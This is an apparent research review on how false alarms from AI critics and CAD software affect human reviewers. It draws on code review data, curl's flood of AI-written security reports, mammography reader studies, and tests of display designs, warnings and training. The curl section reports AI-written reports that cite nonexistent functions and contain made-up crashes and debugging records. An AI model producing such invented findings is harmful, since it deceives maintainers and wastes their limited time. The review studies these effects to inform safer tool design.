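These figures are a poor basis for ranking the tools, partly because the tools comment on different things. Functional defects made up 88% of the resolved comments from Cursor and Codex but 18% of those from Copilot, which also often commented on documentation and alternative solutions. A suggestion to reword documentation may be easier to accept than a claim that the code is broken.

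An unresolved comment may still be correct. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments. In 114, developers had accepted the advice without marking the discussion as resolved, and in another 112 they said the code was intentional. They called the comment incorrect in only 67, or 14%. Few unresolved comments received any reply, so nobody knows why developers left most of them open.

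A review comment can be marked as resolved while the problem remains. Alenezi gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity that is not positive. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the developer blocks negative numbers but forgets zero, so only part of the bug is fixed. In an experiment with artificial code histories, Alenezi tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the lines it refers to have changed. The rule wrongly counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the cases where it was still there. The rate in real projects could be very different.

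Some evidence suggests that developers have become more willing to accept AI comments. The share of CodeRabbit comments they accepted rose by about half a percentage point a month between September 2023 and September 2025, or roughly 12 points overall, while rejections fell by a similar amount. Invalid suggestions also made up a falling share of rejections, but the decline in false alarms alone was not statistically significant. The tool probably improved, although changes in which comments developers replied to could explain part of the trend. The company figures are single results, so they do not show whether acceptance there has changed.

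Lin and colleagues also trained small language models to predict which comments developers would reject, so that a project could hide them. The best model scored 76% on F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Like Google's rule, such a filter could spare developers a lot of useless reading. But because developers also reject valid warnings they don't want to act on, the filter could learn to hide real flaws as well as false alarms.

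### False security reports at curl

The maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, have had to deal with AI-written reports from strangers. In April 2019, the project began paying people who reported security vulnerabilities through the website HackerOne. By September 2025 it was getting three or four reports a week, according to *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote that most did not identify a real security problem. Seven maintainers handled the reports, and assessing one could take from hours to several days.

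Language models have made it easy to produce a convincing false report. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) describes one in which the supposedly faulty function did not exist, the crash never happened, and the record of a debugging session was made up. He also describes the burnout of telling people "This isn't real" many times a day.

The curl project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "the terror reporting". The project also left HackerOne, but *curl security moves again* (2026) announced that it would return on 1 March, still without rewards.

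The reports then improved quickly. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but junk was no longer a problem. The maintainers were confirming 15–16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as large a share as in 2024, and more of the others identified ordinary bugs. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring, even though people had used AI for all of the hundreds of reports in recent months.

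Ending the rewards may have discouraged people who hoped to be paid for junk reports, but better AI models were probably more important. The number of reports went up after the rewards ended, and people from many other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend.

Better reports did not reduce the maintainers' work, since a plausible report needs careful study, while a false one can sometimes be dismissed quickly. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*, recorded that the project received about 10 new reports a day in one week of October. Since 26 October, the project has required people to submit low- and medium-severity reports in public so that others can help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, attributed this change entirely to the large number of reports and wrote that all the key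 maintainers felt overloaded.

The length of AI-written reports adds to the burden. Stenberg complained that they now run to hundreds of lines and are often repetitive, and curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* asks people to explain problems briefly in their own words.

A batch of reports from November shows how much a false-alarm rate depends on the definition. At the project's request, Anthropic scanned curl's code with AI and reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts:

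| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the reports, 91% identified a real problem, but only 11% identified a vulnerability, as they had claimed to. The maintainers had recently become stricter about what they called a vulnerability, which lowered the second figure. The report that was completely wrong could have done the most damage, because its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

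### Flaws that reviewers missed

Stenberg's posts describe how false reports took up time and hurt morale, but they do not show whether those reports led maintainers to dismiss a real vulnerability. In September 2025, when most reports were not real security problems, somebody on the team still usually replied within an hour. This is some evidence against a cry-wolf effect on response times, but it does not show how carefully the maintainers then studied the reports.

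Code review records have a similar gap. They show what developers did with each comment, but not which bugs the developers overlooked elsewhere in the same change. A developer might correctly reject five false alarms, fix one real bug, and miss another because of the time spent on the false alarms. The acceptance figures would show one useful comment out of six, but not the missed bug.

Bugs that people discover after merging a change could help fill this gap. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* used such bugs to test AI reviewers. Researchers could also check whether these bugs are more common in changes that received many false comments. A simple comparison would be hard to interpret, because large, complicated changes may attract more false comments and hide more bugs. A project could avoid this problem by randomly varying how many of the critic's less certain comments developers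 see.

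## Display designs tested against wrong marks

Developers can change what a reviewer sees without making the software more accurate. They can show fewer marks, hold them back until the reviewer has finished searching, reveal them only on request, show how suspicious each one is, or add reasons. These designs address different ways that false alarms lead to missed flaws. For example, a design that reduces distraction may not help a reviewer who too readily assumes that unmarked areas have no flaws.

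### Fewer marks

The simplest way to reduce distraction and checking time is to show fewer marks. Developers can raise the cut-off score for marking a region or cap the number of marks per case. Suppose the software finds four suspicious regions on one woman's mammogram, scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and one on another woman's, scored 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.55, it marks all five. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 removes one mark from the first mammogram and the only mark from the second. Keeping the cut-off at 0.55 but capping marks at two per case removes two from the first and none from the second. A cap therefore removes marks only from cases that have many, where most of the marks must be false because few women have several separate cancers.

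*Computer-aided detection schemes* (Zheng, Leader and colleagues, 2004) tested caps on the number of marks per examination, using 500 examinations, 300 of which showed a malignant mass. At the starting cut-off, the software marked 237 of the masses (79%) and made 0.4 false marks per image, or 1.6 per four-image examination. With a cap of two marks per examination, it marked 220 masses and made 0.21 false marks per image. The cap removed nearly half of the false marks but left 17 more malignant masses unmarked.

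That trade-off looks better at the base rate of ordinary screening. If five women in every 1,000 had a mass like these, the cap would remove roughly 2,700 false marks for each additional cancer it left unmarked. Radiologists also ignore many correct marks, so losing a correct mark would not always mean missing a cancer.

Developers could instead combine the cap with a lower cut-off. This kept the share of marked cancers at 79% and reduced false marks to 0.3 per image. However, the software marked fewer of the separate places where a mass was visible (61.4%, down from 66.1%). It presumably marked more cancers in only one of two views, and Nishikawa and colleagues found that radiologists were twice as likely to reject correct marks that appeared in only one view.

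No radiologists took part in this study, so it shows how a cap changes the marks but not how it changes people's decisions. The group's 2001 reading experiment, in which radiologists did worse with more false marks, suggests that a cap would help them. In a laboratory experiment, however, people did about equally well with a strict cut-off for marks and a lenient one. Twelve volunteers looked for a reddish patch among six patches of coloured dots, while simulated software ringed suspicious patches. With the strict cut-off, it ringed 80% of the targets and 5% of the other patches, which put an average of 0.3 false rings on a display without a target. With the lenient one, it ringed 95% and 20%, which raised that average to 1.2. With so few volunteers, and a score that combined misses with false reports, the experiment could easily have overlooked a modest change in misses.

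A strict cut-off may also lead reviewers to pass more flawed cases. In one reader study, radiologists read a set of cases with far more cancers than usual, with and without AI information calibrated to ordinary screening. With the AI, their specificity rose from 67% to 86%, while their sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. They became better at telling cancers from healthy tissue (d' rose from about 1.3 to 1.8), but their threshold for flagging a case also rose, enough that they missed more cancers. Some radiologists had correctly suspected a cancer but changed their minds because the AI was wrong.

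### Marks shown after an unaided search

The original instructions for CAD were for radiologists to search the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. This order should keep false marks from distracting them during the first search, and it lets them form an independent opinion to compare with the software's.

Researchers at the University of Warwick tested it with 20 volunteers who had no medical training. The task resembled the earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, with cancerous masses pasted into normal mammograms. Each volunteer saw 1,000 images in each of two sessions, and 10% of the images contained a cancer. The software's red box was around the cancer in 60% of these, in the wrong place in 20% and absent in 20%. It also appeared on a quarter of the healthy images. In one session, any box appeared with the image. In the other, volunteers first answered without a box,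 then saw the image again with any box and could change their answer.

Volunteers missed 21% of the cancers when the box came later and 29% when it came immediately, without a significant difference in false reports. The researchers concluded that clinics should show marks second by default. But the averages conceal opposite effects:

| What the software did | Effect of showing the box later |
|---|---|
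| Box around the cancer | More cancers missed (11%, compared with 6%) |
| Box only in the wrong place | Fewer cancers missed |
| No box on this image | No significant difference |

The balance therefore depends on how often the software is right. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that if the software had correctly marked 90% of the cancers, the delayed box would have raised the share of cancers that volunteers missed by two or three percentage points. Volunteers may have found it easier to dismiss a correct mark when they had already committed to a different answer.

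The gain on cancers with a misplaced box is also doubtful because, as in the earlier experiments, volunteers got credit for finding a cancer even if they mistook the boxed tissue for it. They spent about 1.3 seconds on the first look and 0.5 seconds on the second, which is hardly long enough for a new search, and the researchers thought that volunteers probably trusted the box. Similarly, a code reviewer who rejects a flawed program because of an invented bug would get credit for catching the flaw if nobody checked the reason.

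People may also search less carefully when they know that marks are coming. Du-Crow and colleagues (2019) found some evidence of this in an eye-tracking experiment, in which people expecting marks covered less of the image in their first search than people working without marks. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) cites an experiment in which showing marks from the start shortened readings but lowered sensitivity compared with reading without CAD.

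People who search before seeing the AI's answer can still abandon a correct answer of their own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes a 2026 study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms with an AI that suggested a suspicion category for each. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the suggestions up or down by one category. Radiologists followed the altered suggestion in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first. When they saw it after making their own assessment, they abandoned a correct assessment for the wrong suggestion in 33.9% of cases.

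The order therefore seems to have made little difference, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The first may include errors that radiologists would have made without the suggestion, but the second counts only correct answers that they gave up. These radiologists could also revise their assessments in either direction, whereas CAD's original rules let radiologists add a finding after seeing the marks but not withdraw one. That restriction may protect against misses more than the order does.

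Tufano and colleagues advise reviewing code before opening the critic's comments. A reviewer who first reads all the code unaided saves no time by having a critic, but may still find more bugs.

### Marks on request

A third design shows a mark only when the reader asks about that place. Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a workstation on which readers clicked on anything that looked suspicious. If the software had also flagged that place, it displayed the outline and a score, coloured from yellow for low suspicion to red for high. All other marks stayed hidden, so a false mark could not distract a reader who had not clicked on it.

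The design gives up CAD's original purpose of pointing out cancers that the reader has overlooked. Samulski and colleagues accepted this because many of the cancers that radiologists miss are ones they looked at and judged harmless. For these, a second opinion about the spot may be more useful than a prompt to look at it.

Four screening radiologists and five other people with some skill in reading mammograms judged 120 cases, with and without the system. Forty cases had cancers that the original screening had missed. The researchers averaged each reader's sensitivity over thresholds at which the reader would recall 0% to 10% of healthy women. They also tested a formula that combined the reader's suspicion score for each reported place with the software's score, without showing the reader any marks.

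| Readers | No marks | Marks on request | Scores combined by formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four radiologists | 24.9% | 29.3% | 32.7% |
| Five other readers | 25.2% | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| All nine | 25.1% | 34.8% | 32.9% |

Across all nine readers, the gain from marks on request was statistically significant, but most of it came from those who were not radiologists. One of the four radiologists did worse with the system. For the radiologists, the formula produced a higher average than their own use of the marks. This suggests that they gave the software's opinion too little weight, but four people are too few to be confident of that.

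The system hid many false alarms. Readers on average never opened about half of the software's 546 false marks across the cases. They also left 5 of the 41 correct marks unopened. Reading took about 85 seconds per case with or without the system.

A later Dutch study by Rianne Hupse and colleagues compared marks on request with ordinary marks, which Samulski and colleagues had not done. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* reports that nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 cases, 80 of them with cancer, once with each kind of mark. They performed better with marks on request, while ordinary marks had no major effect on their performance.

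The article gives sensitivities of 91% with marks on request and 84% with ordinary marks, or 73 and 67 of the 80 cancers. Twelve readers would have made 960 judgements on those cancers, so these figures may be the share of cancers that the software flagged in each mode, not the share that readers detected. A system that hides its marks can use a lower cut-off, because readers will not see most of the extra false marks. The marks on request also came with a suspicion score, which the ordinary marks lacked. The results therefore support the marks-on-request design as a whole, but they do not show how much of the improvement came from hiding the marks.

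Laboratory results are less encouraging. In *Suspicious minds* (Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman, 2020), more than 40 volunteers searched artificial images for clusters of calcifications, which appeared in 40% of the images. Sensitivity was 67.3% without marks and 65.7% when volunteers could request them, and false reports fell from 0.26 to 0.22 per image. Neither difference was significant.

| What appeared after a click | Typical number per volunteer | Share then reported as a cluster |
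|---|---|---|
| Correct mark | 15 of 36 available | 92.8% |
| False mark | 10 of 200 available | 71.3% |
| No mark | About 108 places | 1.2% |

The typical volunteer saw only a twentieth of the false marks, as intended, but also left more than half of the correct ones unopened. When a false mark did appear, volunteers usually reported a cluster there, although they may already have been inclined to do so. When they clicked and no mark appeared, they almost never reported anything. A reviewer who asks a critic about a suspicious line and gets no objection could be reassured in the same way. Showing marks only on request may reduce distraction, but it may also make reviewers trust the lack of an objection more, because they take it as an answer to their specific question.

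The Warwick researchers found that people may not ask for the software's marks often enough. In another experiment, 19 volunteers answered each question unaided and then chose whether to see the marks. They asked on only 34% of images, and no more often when there was a cancer. They missed 32% of the cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but made false reports on 17% of healthy images instead of 30%. False reports fell largely because the volunteers had not looked at the false marks. When they did ask to see the marks, a false box led to more false reports than one that appeared automatically. The volunteers were not always trying hard. The researchers discarded 14% of the responses, nearly all because they came within a fifth of a second.

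Radiologists may ask for the AI's suggestion more often. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues also hid it behind a button, and their radiologists pressed the button for 84% of the mammograms. People may also ask more often if they have a reason to do well. Drew and colleagues (2020) awarded points for accuracy in a letter search and found that showing marks only on request reduced the harm from wrong marks when targets were rare, but they did not compare the two displays directly.

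### Marks that show the strength of suspicion

An ordinary mark looks the same whether a region barely passes the cut-off or the software scores it as almost certainly cancerous. A graded mark shows the difference, so that readers can dismiss weak marks quickly without learning to dismiss strong ones. It is meant to reduce both the cry-wolf effect and the time spent on checking.

In the signal detection model, a reviewer with a d' of 2 should lower their threshold by 0.69 in response to a flag that is four times as likely on a flawed change as on a sound one. If the critic distinguishes weak flags, which are only 1.5 times as likely on a flawed change, from strong ones, which are 20 times as likely, the reviewer should lower the threshold by 0.20 for a weak flag and by 1.50 for a strong one. If the flags look identical, the reviewer has to respond to both kinds in the same way.

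In the study that used patches of coloured dots to compare cut-offs, researchers also tested graded marks. Every patch got a ring, not just the most suspicious ones, and the ring's colour showed how suspicious the software rated the patch. Volunteers distinguished displays with and without a target significantly better with graded rings than with ordinary ones. When targets appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, the advantage over the lenient cut-off was significant, but the advantage over the strict one was not. In a third experiment, volunteers also did better when the software put graded rings only around patches above its cut-off. Developers therefore may not need to colour a whole image to get most of the benefit.

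The advantage was small in all three experiments, and the researchers doubted that graded marks would make CAD clearly valuable in clinics. The simulated software was also unusually helpful because its information was independent of what the volunteers could see. In practice, the same cancers are often difficult for both software and radiologists.

A score is useful only if it distinguishes correct marks from false ones. In the experiment by Du-Crow and colleagues, volunteers were more likely to act on marks with higher scores, whether the marks were right or wrong. But the researchers had given false marks the same range of scores as correct ones, so the scores could not help anyone tell them apart. The experiment is therefore a poor test of accurate scores, but it suggests that if an AI critic gives invented bugs the same confidence scores as real ones, showing those scores could make the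 false alarms more persuasive. In the study by Taib and colleagues, many of the false marks had low scores, which may have helped radiologists dismiss them.

### Messages about the whole case

Some AI systems give one verdict on a whole mammogram and mark nothing on it. This display might reduce distraction because no box draws the reader's eyes to healthy tissue. The Warwick group tested it in 2024 with 152 volunteers, who each searched 300 mammograms, 30 of which showed a cancer. A message recommending recall appeared beside 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so about 18% of the recall messages were correct.

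The researchers showed some volunteers the message "Cancer Present" and others "Cancer Likely". They also varied whether the software commented only on suspicious images or labeled the others too, with messages such as "Cancer Absent". Volunteers still made more false reports when the software wrongly recommended recall. When it commented on every image, they missed more cancers overall, and the gap in detection between cancers it had flagged and cancers it had passed was wider, which suggests that an explicit all-clear is more dangerous than an absence of marks.

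The milder wording narrowed that gap, but this was not clearly an improvement. Volunteers who saw "Cancer Likely" only on suspicious images missed more cancers when the correct message appeared than when no message did, which the researchers couldn't explain. Volunteers missed the fewest cancers overall when "Cancer Present" appeared only on suspicious images. Every group saw messages, so the displays can be compared with each other but not with unaided reading.

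Du-Crow and colleagues found that a score for the whole image can also mislead. When they added a score from 1 to 10 to their display with marks on request, volunteers spent significantly longer on each image, but their sensitivity did not change significantly. On images with scores above 7, they made at least a third more false reports than on the same images without a score. The volunteers seem to have taken a high score to mean that there was something to find, and kept looking until they had something to report.

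A code critic that ends each review with an overall verdict would have both risks, because "No issues found" resembles the all-clear message and "This change has serious problems" resembles the high score.

### Heat maps, outlines and records

Reviewers may recognise a wrong mark more easily if they can see what it is based on. In medical imaging, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. The evidence on whether heat maps help is contradictory.

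In Pesapane's study, radiologists read the mammograms a third time with heat maps added to the AI's suggestions. The share of altered suggestions that misled them fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when the suggestion came first, and from 33.9% to 17.2% when it came second. The least experienced radiologists improved most, from 41.7% to 20.0% when the suggestion came first. The most experienced were still misled by about one altered suggestion in six.

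The true benefit may be smaller. After statistical adjustment, heat maps cut the odds of following a wrong suggestion by 44%, which would lower the rate from 36.1% to about 24%. Every radiologist also used the heat maps last, after already reading each case twice, though at least a month passed between readings. The study had only two radiologists at each level of experience.

A more serious problem is that the researchers had altered the AI's suggestions. If the heat maps still reflected the AI's original analysis, some would have contradicted the altered advice and revealed the error. When an AI is actually wrong, its heat map is more likely to support the mistake. AuntMinnieEurope also does not report separate results for suggestions that were too suspicious and those that were too reassuring, so it is unclear how much heat maps helped with false alarms.

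Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found no benefit from explanations. They recruited 92 radiologists, mostly from Iran, to judge 15 mammograms online. The supposed AI suggested a category for each breast, and 8 of its 30 suggestions were wrong, four too high and four too low. One group of radiologists saw only the suggestions, a second could also open a heat map, and a third had both a heat map and a chart showing how features such as a lump's shape and margin contributed to each suggestion.

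Radiologists chose the right category 78% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. Their errors did not differ significantly between the groups. They opened the heat maps for 83% of the mammograms where these were available, so they had not simply ignored them. They seldom looked at the charts for more than two seconds. False alarms misled radiologists somewhat less often than false reassurance did. Their answers were too high in 58% of cases where the AI's category was too high, and too low in 73% of cases where it was too low.

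This study had many more radiologists than Pesapane's but divided them among seven groups, including some for a separate experiment on attitudes to AI. With only about 13 radiologists per group, it could have missed a moderate benefit. A senior radiologist also drew the heat maps by hand, so they could not reveal a real AI's reasoning. Neither study shows how heat maps affect a search for a second abnormality. A heat map could help a radiologist reject a false mark and still draw attention away from a cancer elsewhere, as Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues point out.

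Outlining a finding is a simpler way to show what the AI flagged. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with their invented results for chest X-rays, and also varied what they told radiologists about record-keeping. They said in one session that the AI's results would be deleted after the evaluation, and in the other two that the results would be kept. In one of those two, a box outlined the suspicious area.

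Keeping the AI's result could encourage defensive decisions, because a radiologist who dismisses a warning may worry about how that will look if the patient later turns out to have cancer. Without outlines, radiologists recommended an unnecessary scan after 86.0% of the false alarms when they thought the results would be kept, and after 80.5% when they thought the results would be deleted. Outlines also appeared to help radiologists catch cancers that the AI had called normal. Radiologists missed 33.0% of these cancers when they had no outlines, and 20.7% when outlines accompanied the AI's other findings.

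Each of these differences amounts to only two or three decisions, because the study had so few X-rays with wrong AI results. The effect of the outlines is also hard to explain, since the AI had nothing to outline on an X-ray it labeled normal. Perhaps radiologists saw an AI that drew boxes as a tool for finding particular spots, and so gave less weight to its normal results. If a hospital deleted the AI's results, it could no longer study how its radiologists responded to false alarms.

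### Code review and fact-checking

The evidence on caps, graded marks, heat maps and record-keeping comes from medical images or laboratory search tasks, so applying it to AI critics takes some guesswork. For example, a cap could be riskier for code, because programs often have several bugs, while a mammogram rarely shows more than one cancer. OpenAI's Force Sampling Beam Search can make critiques shorter or longer, but its developers did not compare how many bugs people missed at different critique lengths.

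Developers have tried both immediate and on-request reviews in ordinary work. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, built two versions of an AI assistant for WirelessCar, a Swedish software company. One began with a summary of the code change and a list of possible problems, while the other only answered questions when asked. The researchers chose the second design partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that developers concentrated on the parts of the code that an AI review flagged. Ten developers reviewed two real changes, one with each version, and then discussed the versions in interviews. The researchers varied which version was used for which change.

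Most participants preferred to have the AI's review first, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some said they would rather ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. Several worried about relying on the assistant too much. One developer said of the immediate review, "I could miss something else, because I would focus on those improvements". The same developer suggested a mixture in which the AI summarises the change, the developer looks for problems, and only then the AI says whether there are any more.

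The study measured preferences and did not count the bugs that developers missed. The version developers preferred may have been the riskier one, because the quick overview they liked might have narrowed their search. Developers also struggled to pick out the important problems in long summaries, and the researchers recommended short comments that put critical findings first and name the exact file and line. Such comments would make false alarms quicker to check, whichever version a company chose.

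Another option is to show reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict. Jain and colleagues tested this with people checking the accuracy of statements. When the AI showed its label, explanation and confidence, people relied on it too much. When it showed only search results and the relevant evidence, they trusted it more appropriately. Benk and Miller's experiment is consistent with this finding. Tools for exploring the evidence shifted people's thresholds only when the tools came with a recommendation.

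For code, the equivalent might be an input and the output it produces, which the reviewer can check by running the program. This check would often expose an invented bug immediately. The approach is harder to apply to flaws such as poor design, where there may be nothing to run. The AI can also choose evidence badly, and a reviewer who sees only the passages that look suspicious may still search in the wrong place.

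## Training and instructions tested against wrong marks

Warning reviewers about false marks takes less work than redesigning the display. Developers can tell reviewers that the software makes mistakes, or let them practise with software that makes some. Either approach could change how much weight reviewers give to marks and to the absence of marks.

### Warnings about CAD's mistakes

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 volunteers untrained in reading mammograms. As in the earlier Warwick experiments, a red box correctly marked 60% of the masses and was misplaced or missing for the rest. In each experiment, half the volunteers read a message about the benefits of the boxes and half read one about their drawbacks.

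In the first experiment, the messages were mild. One said that the boxes greatly helped people find cancers, and the other said that the boxes were likely to make people miss a cancer if used incorrectly. In the second and third experiments, one group read that the boxes were accurate and should be used. The other group read that people can rely on the boxes and fail to search properly, that the boxes were often wrong, and "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them".

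| Messages | Images with a mass | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | False reports on healthy images with a box | Misses when the box was correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer after the warning | Fewer after the warning | No significant difference |
| Strong | 10% | No significant difference | Fewer after the warning | No significant difference |

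The evidence that the strong warning reduced misses is weak. In the second experiment, the data were only about twice as likely if the warning affected misses when the box was misplaced as if it did not. The evidence for an effect on false reports is stronger, particularly in the third experiment, where the data were almost nine times as likely if the warning had an effect as if it did not.

The warning could have reduced misses by more than the measured amount. Volunteers again got credit for a cancer if they mistook the boxed tissue for it, and the warned group probably got less of this undeserved credit because it accepted boxed healthy tissue less often. The warning seems to have protected volunteers only from false marks, since it did not significantly reduce misses on images without a box.

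The warning also did not make volunteers miss more of the correctly boxed cancers, partly because they didn't obey it. Even volunteers told to ignore the boxes missed boxed cancers less often than unboxed ones. Kunar and Watson concluded that people cannot easily ignore such conspicuous marks.

Every volunteer read either a warning or a recommendation. This is a serious weakness because, without a group that read neither, the experiments cannot show whether the warning helped or the recommendation did harm. The strong warning also combined a fact about errors with an order to ignore the boxes. A company that pays for an AI critic is unlikely to give its reviewers that order.

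### Warnings about wrong AI advice

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) included groups that received no warning. Participants played clinicians and judged whether pictures of tissue showed a disease, which depended on whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI labelled each of 60 pictures as positive or negative. It mislabelled 10, all with the same mix of dark and light cells. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI. The table shows how often they misjudged pictures with the mix that the AI had mislabelled.

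| Experiment | What people read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 175 students | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Second, 198 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% | 14% |
| Second | Nothing about mistakes | 30% | 28% |
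| Third, 243 people online | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| Third | Nothing about mistakes | 35% | 24% |
| Third | The same warning, but no AI help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling people an AI's error rate rather than its accuracy, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly. The first experiment is better evidence for giving people some figure than for choosing one wording over the other.

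The general warning worked well in the second experiment but made little difference in the third while the AI was on. Across both experiments, error rates were roughly 24% with the warning and 32% without it, so a warning probably helps a little. But a lot of harm can remain. In the third experiment, people who had both the AI and the warning made errors on 32% of these pictures, compared with 4% for people who had no AI help.

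It made no significant difference whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or false reassurances. But each picture received only one label, so the experiments could not show whether a false alarm makes someone overlook a different problem.

People's estimates of the AI's error rate were fairly accurate. In the third experiment, those who had noticed mistakes put it at about 20%, when it was actually 17%. Knowing how often an AI is wrong evidently does not make people reject its wrong advice, even in an easy task.

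### Practice with an aid that fails

Letting people experience failures can work better than telling them about failures, but the benefit may be limited to the type of failure they practised with. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) had 24 engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when it detected a fault, named the cause and recommended a repair. The students could check all of this against the system's readings.

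Bahner and colleagues warned all the students that the aid could fail. During practice, the aid also failed to report two real faults for half of the students. After each 20-minute session, the experimenter told students how well they had detected faults, so they knew what they had missed. In the test that followed, the aid handled 11 of 14 faults correctly, missed two, and gave the wrong cause for the last one.

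| Failure in the test | Students who were only warned | Students who had practised with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| First fault the aid missed | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second fault the aid missed | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong cause named | About 74% accepted it | About 74% accepted it |

Students who had practised with missed faults checked the readings more often while the aid was silent, but checked its diagnoses no more thoroughly than the other students. Bahner and colleagues describe a 2006 study by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper in which practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not make them check more when the aid was silent.

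Practice with invented bugs may therefore teach code reviewers to check a critic's comments without teaching them to read the code it left unmarked. Reviewers probably need practice with both. Neither study included plain false alarms, since the wrong diagnoses concerned real faults. The closest equivalent in code review is a critic that flags a buggy program for the wrong reason, and a reviewer who accepts that reason leaves the real bug in place.

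About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it, so checking more does not always reveal the mistake. The rest had checked too little. On earlier faults, students who rejected the diagnosis had examined an average of 89% of the relevant readings, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

The warned students improved sharply after the aid first failed them in the test. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey also found in *Misuse of automation* that failures strongly affected how people used a similar aid. But a fault in a life-support system soon becomes obvious, while a missed cancer or security bug may stay hidden for years. Reviewers in medicine and security may need staged failures because they seldom find out about real ones in time to learn from them.

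### Doctors trained to use AI

Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run between June and August 2025, in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT (using GPT-4o). The other half could consult recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

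Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received some flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the planted errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

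Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. To measure its effect, researchers would have to give flawed advice to doctors with and without the training. A wrong diagnosis also combines two errors, since it suggests a disease the patient does not have and leaves out the one they do.

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on the abilities and limits of AI, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they knew it had changed their minds but did not seem able to tell whether the change was for the better. This study had no group without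 the lecture either.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concluded that automation bias occurs in novices and experts alike and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if it means that no known training removes the problem, but training can reduce it. In Bahner and colleagues' test, practice with missed faults greatly reduced the first error.

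### Feedback and planted test cases

Reviewers can use an AI for a long time without learning to recognise its mistakes. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* tested a related skill: telling AI-written texts from human ones. Previous experience with AI made a negligible difference, but training with explicit feedback improved people's judgements. It also corrected false assumptions, such as the belief that more readable texts are usually written by people.

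Teaching can have uneven results. In *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, five readers tried to recognise manipulated medical images before and after a lesson about them. Two improved, two stayed about the same and one got worse. On the manipulated images of positive cases, one reader's accuracy rose from 53% to 72%, while another's fell from 43% to 28%. The lesson seems to have confused the reader whose accuracy fell, and an average across readers would have hidden this.

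Planted test cases could give reviewers feedback during ordinary work. A software team might occasionally add a known bug to a code change, let the critic comment on something else, and tell the reviewer afterwards whether they had caught the bug. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe inserted known cancers into a screening service's normal work, which shows that planting cases is feasible. Their aim was to measure misses, not to find out whether planted cases keep readers alert.

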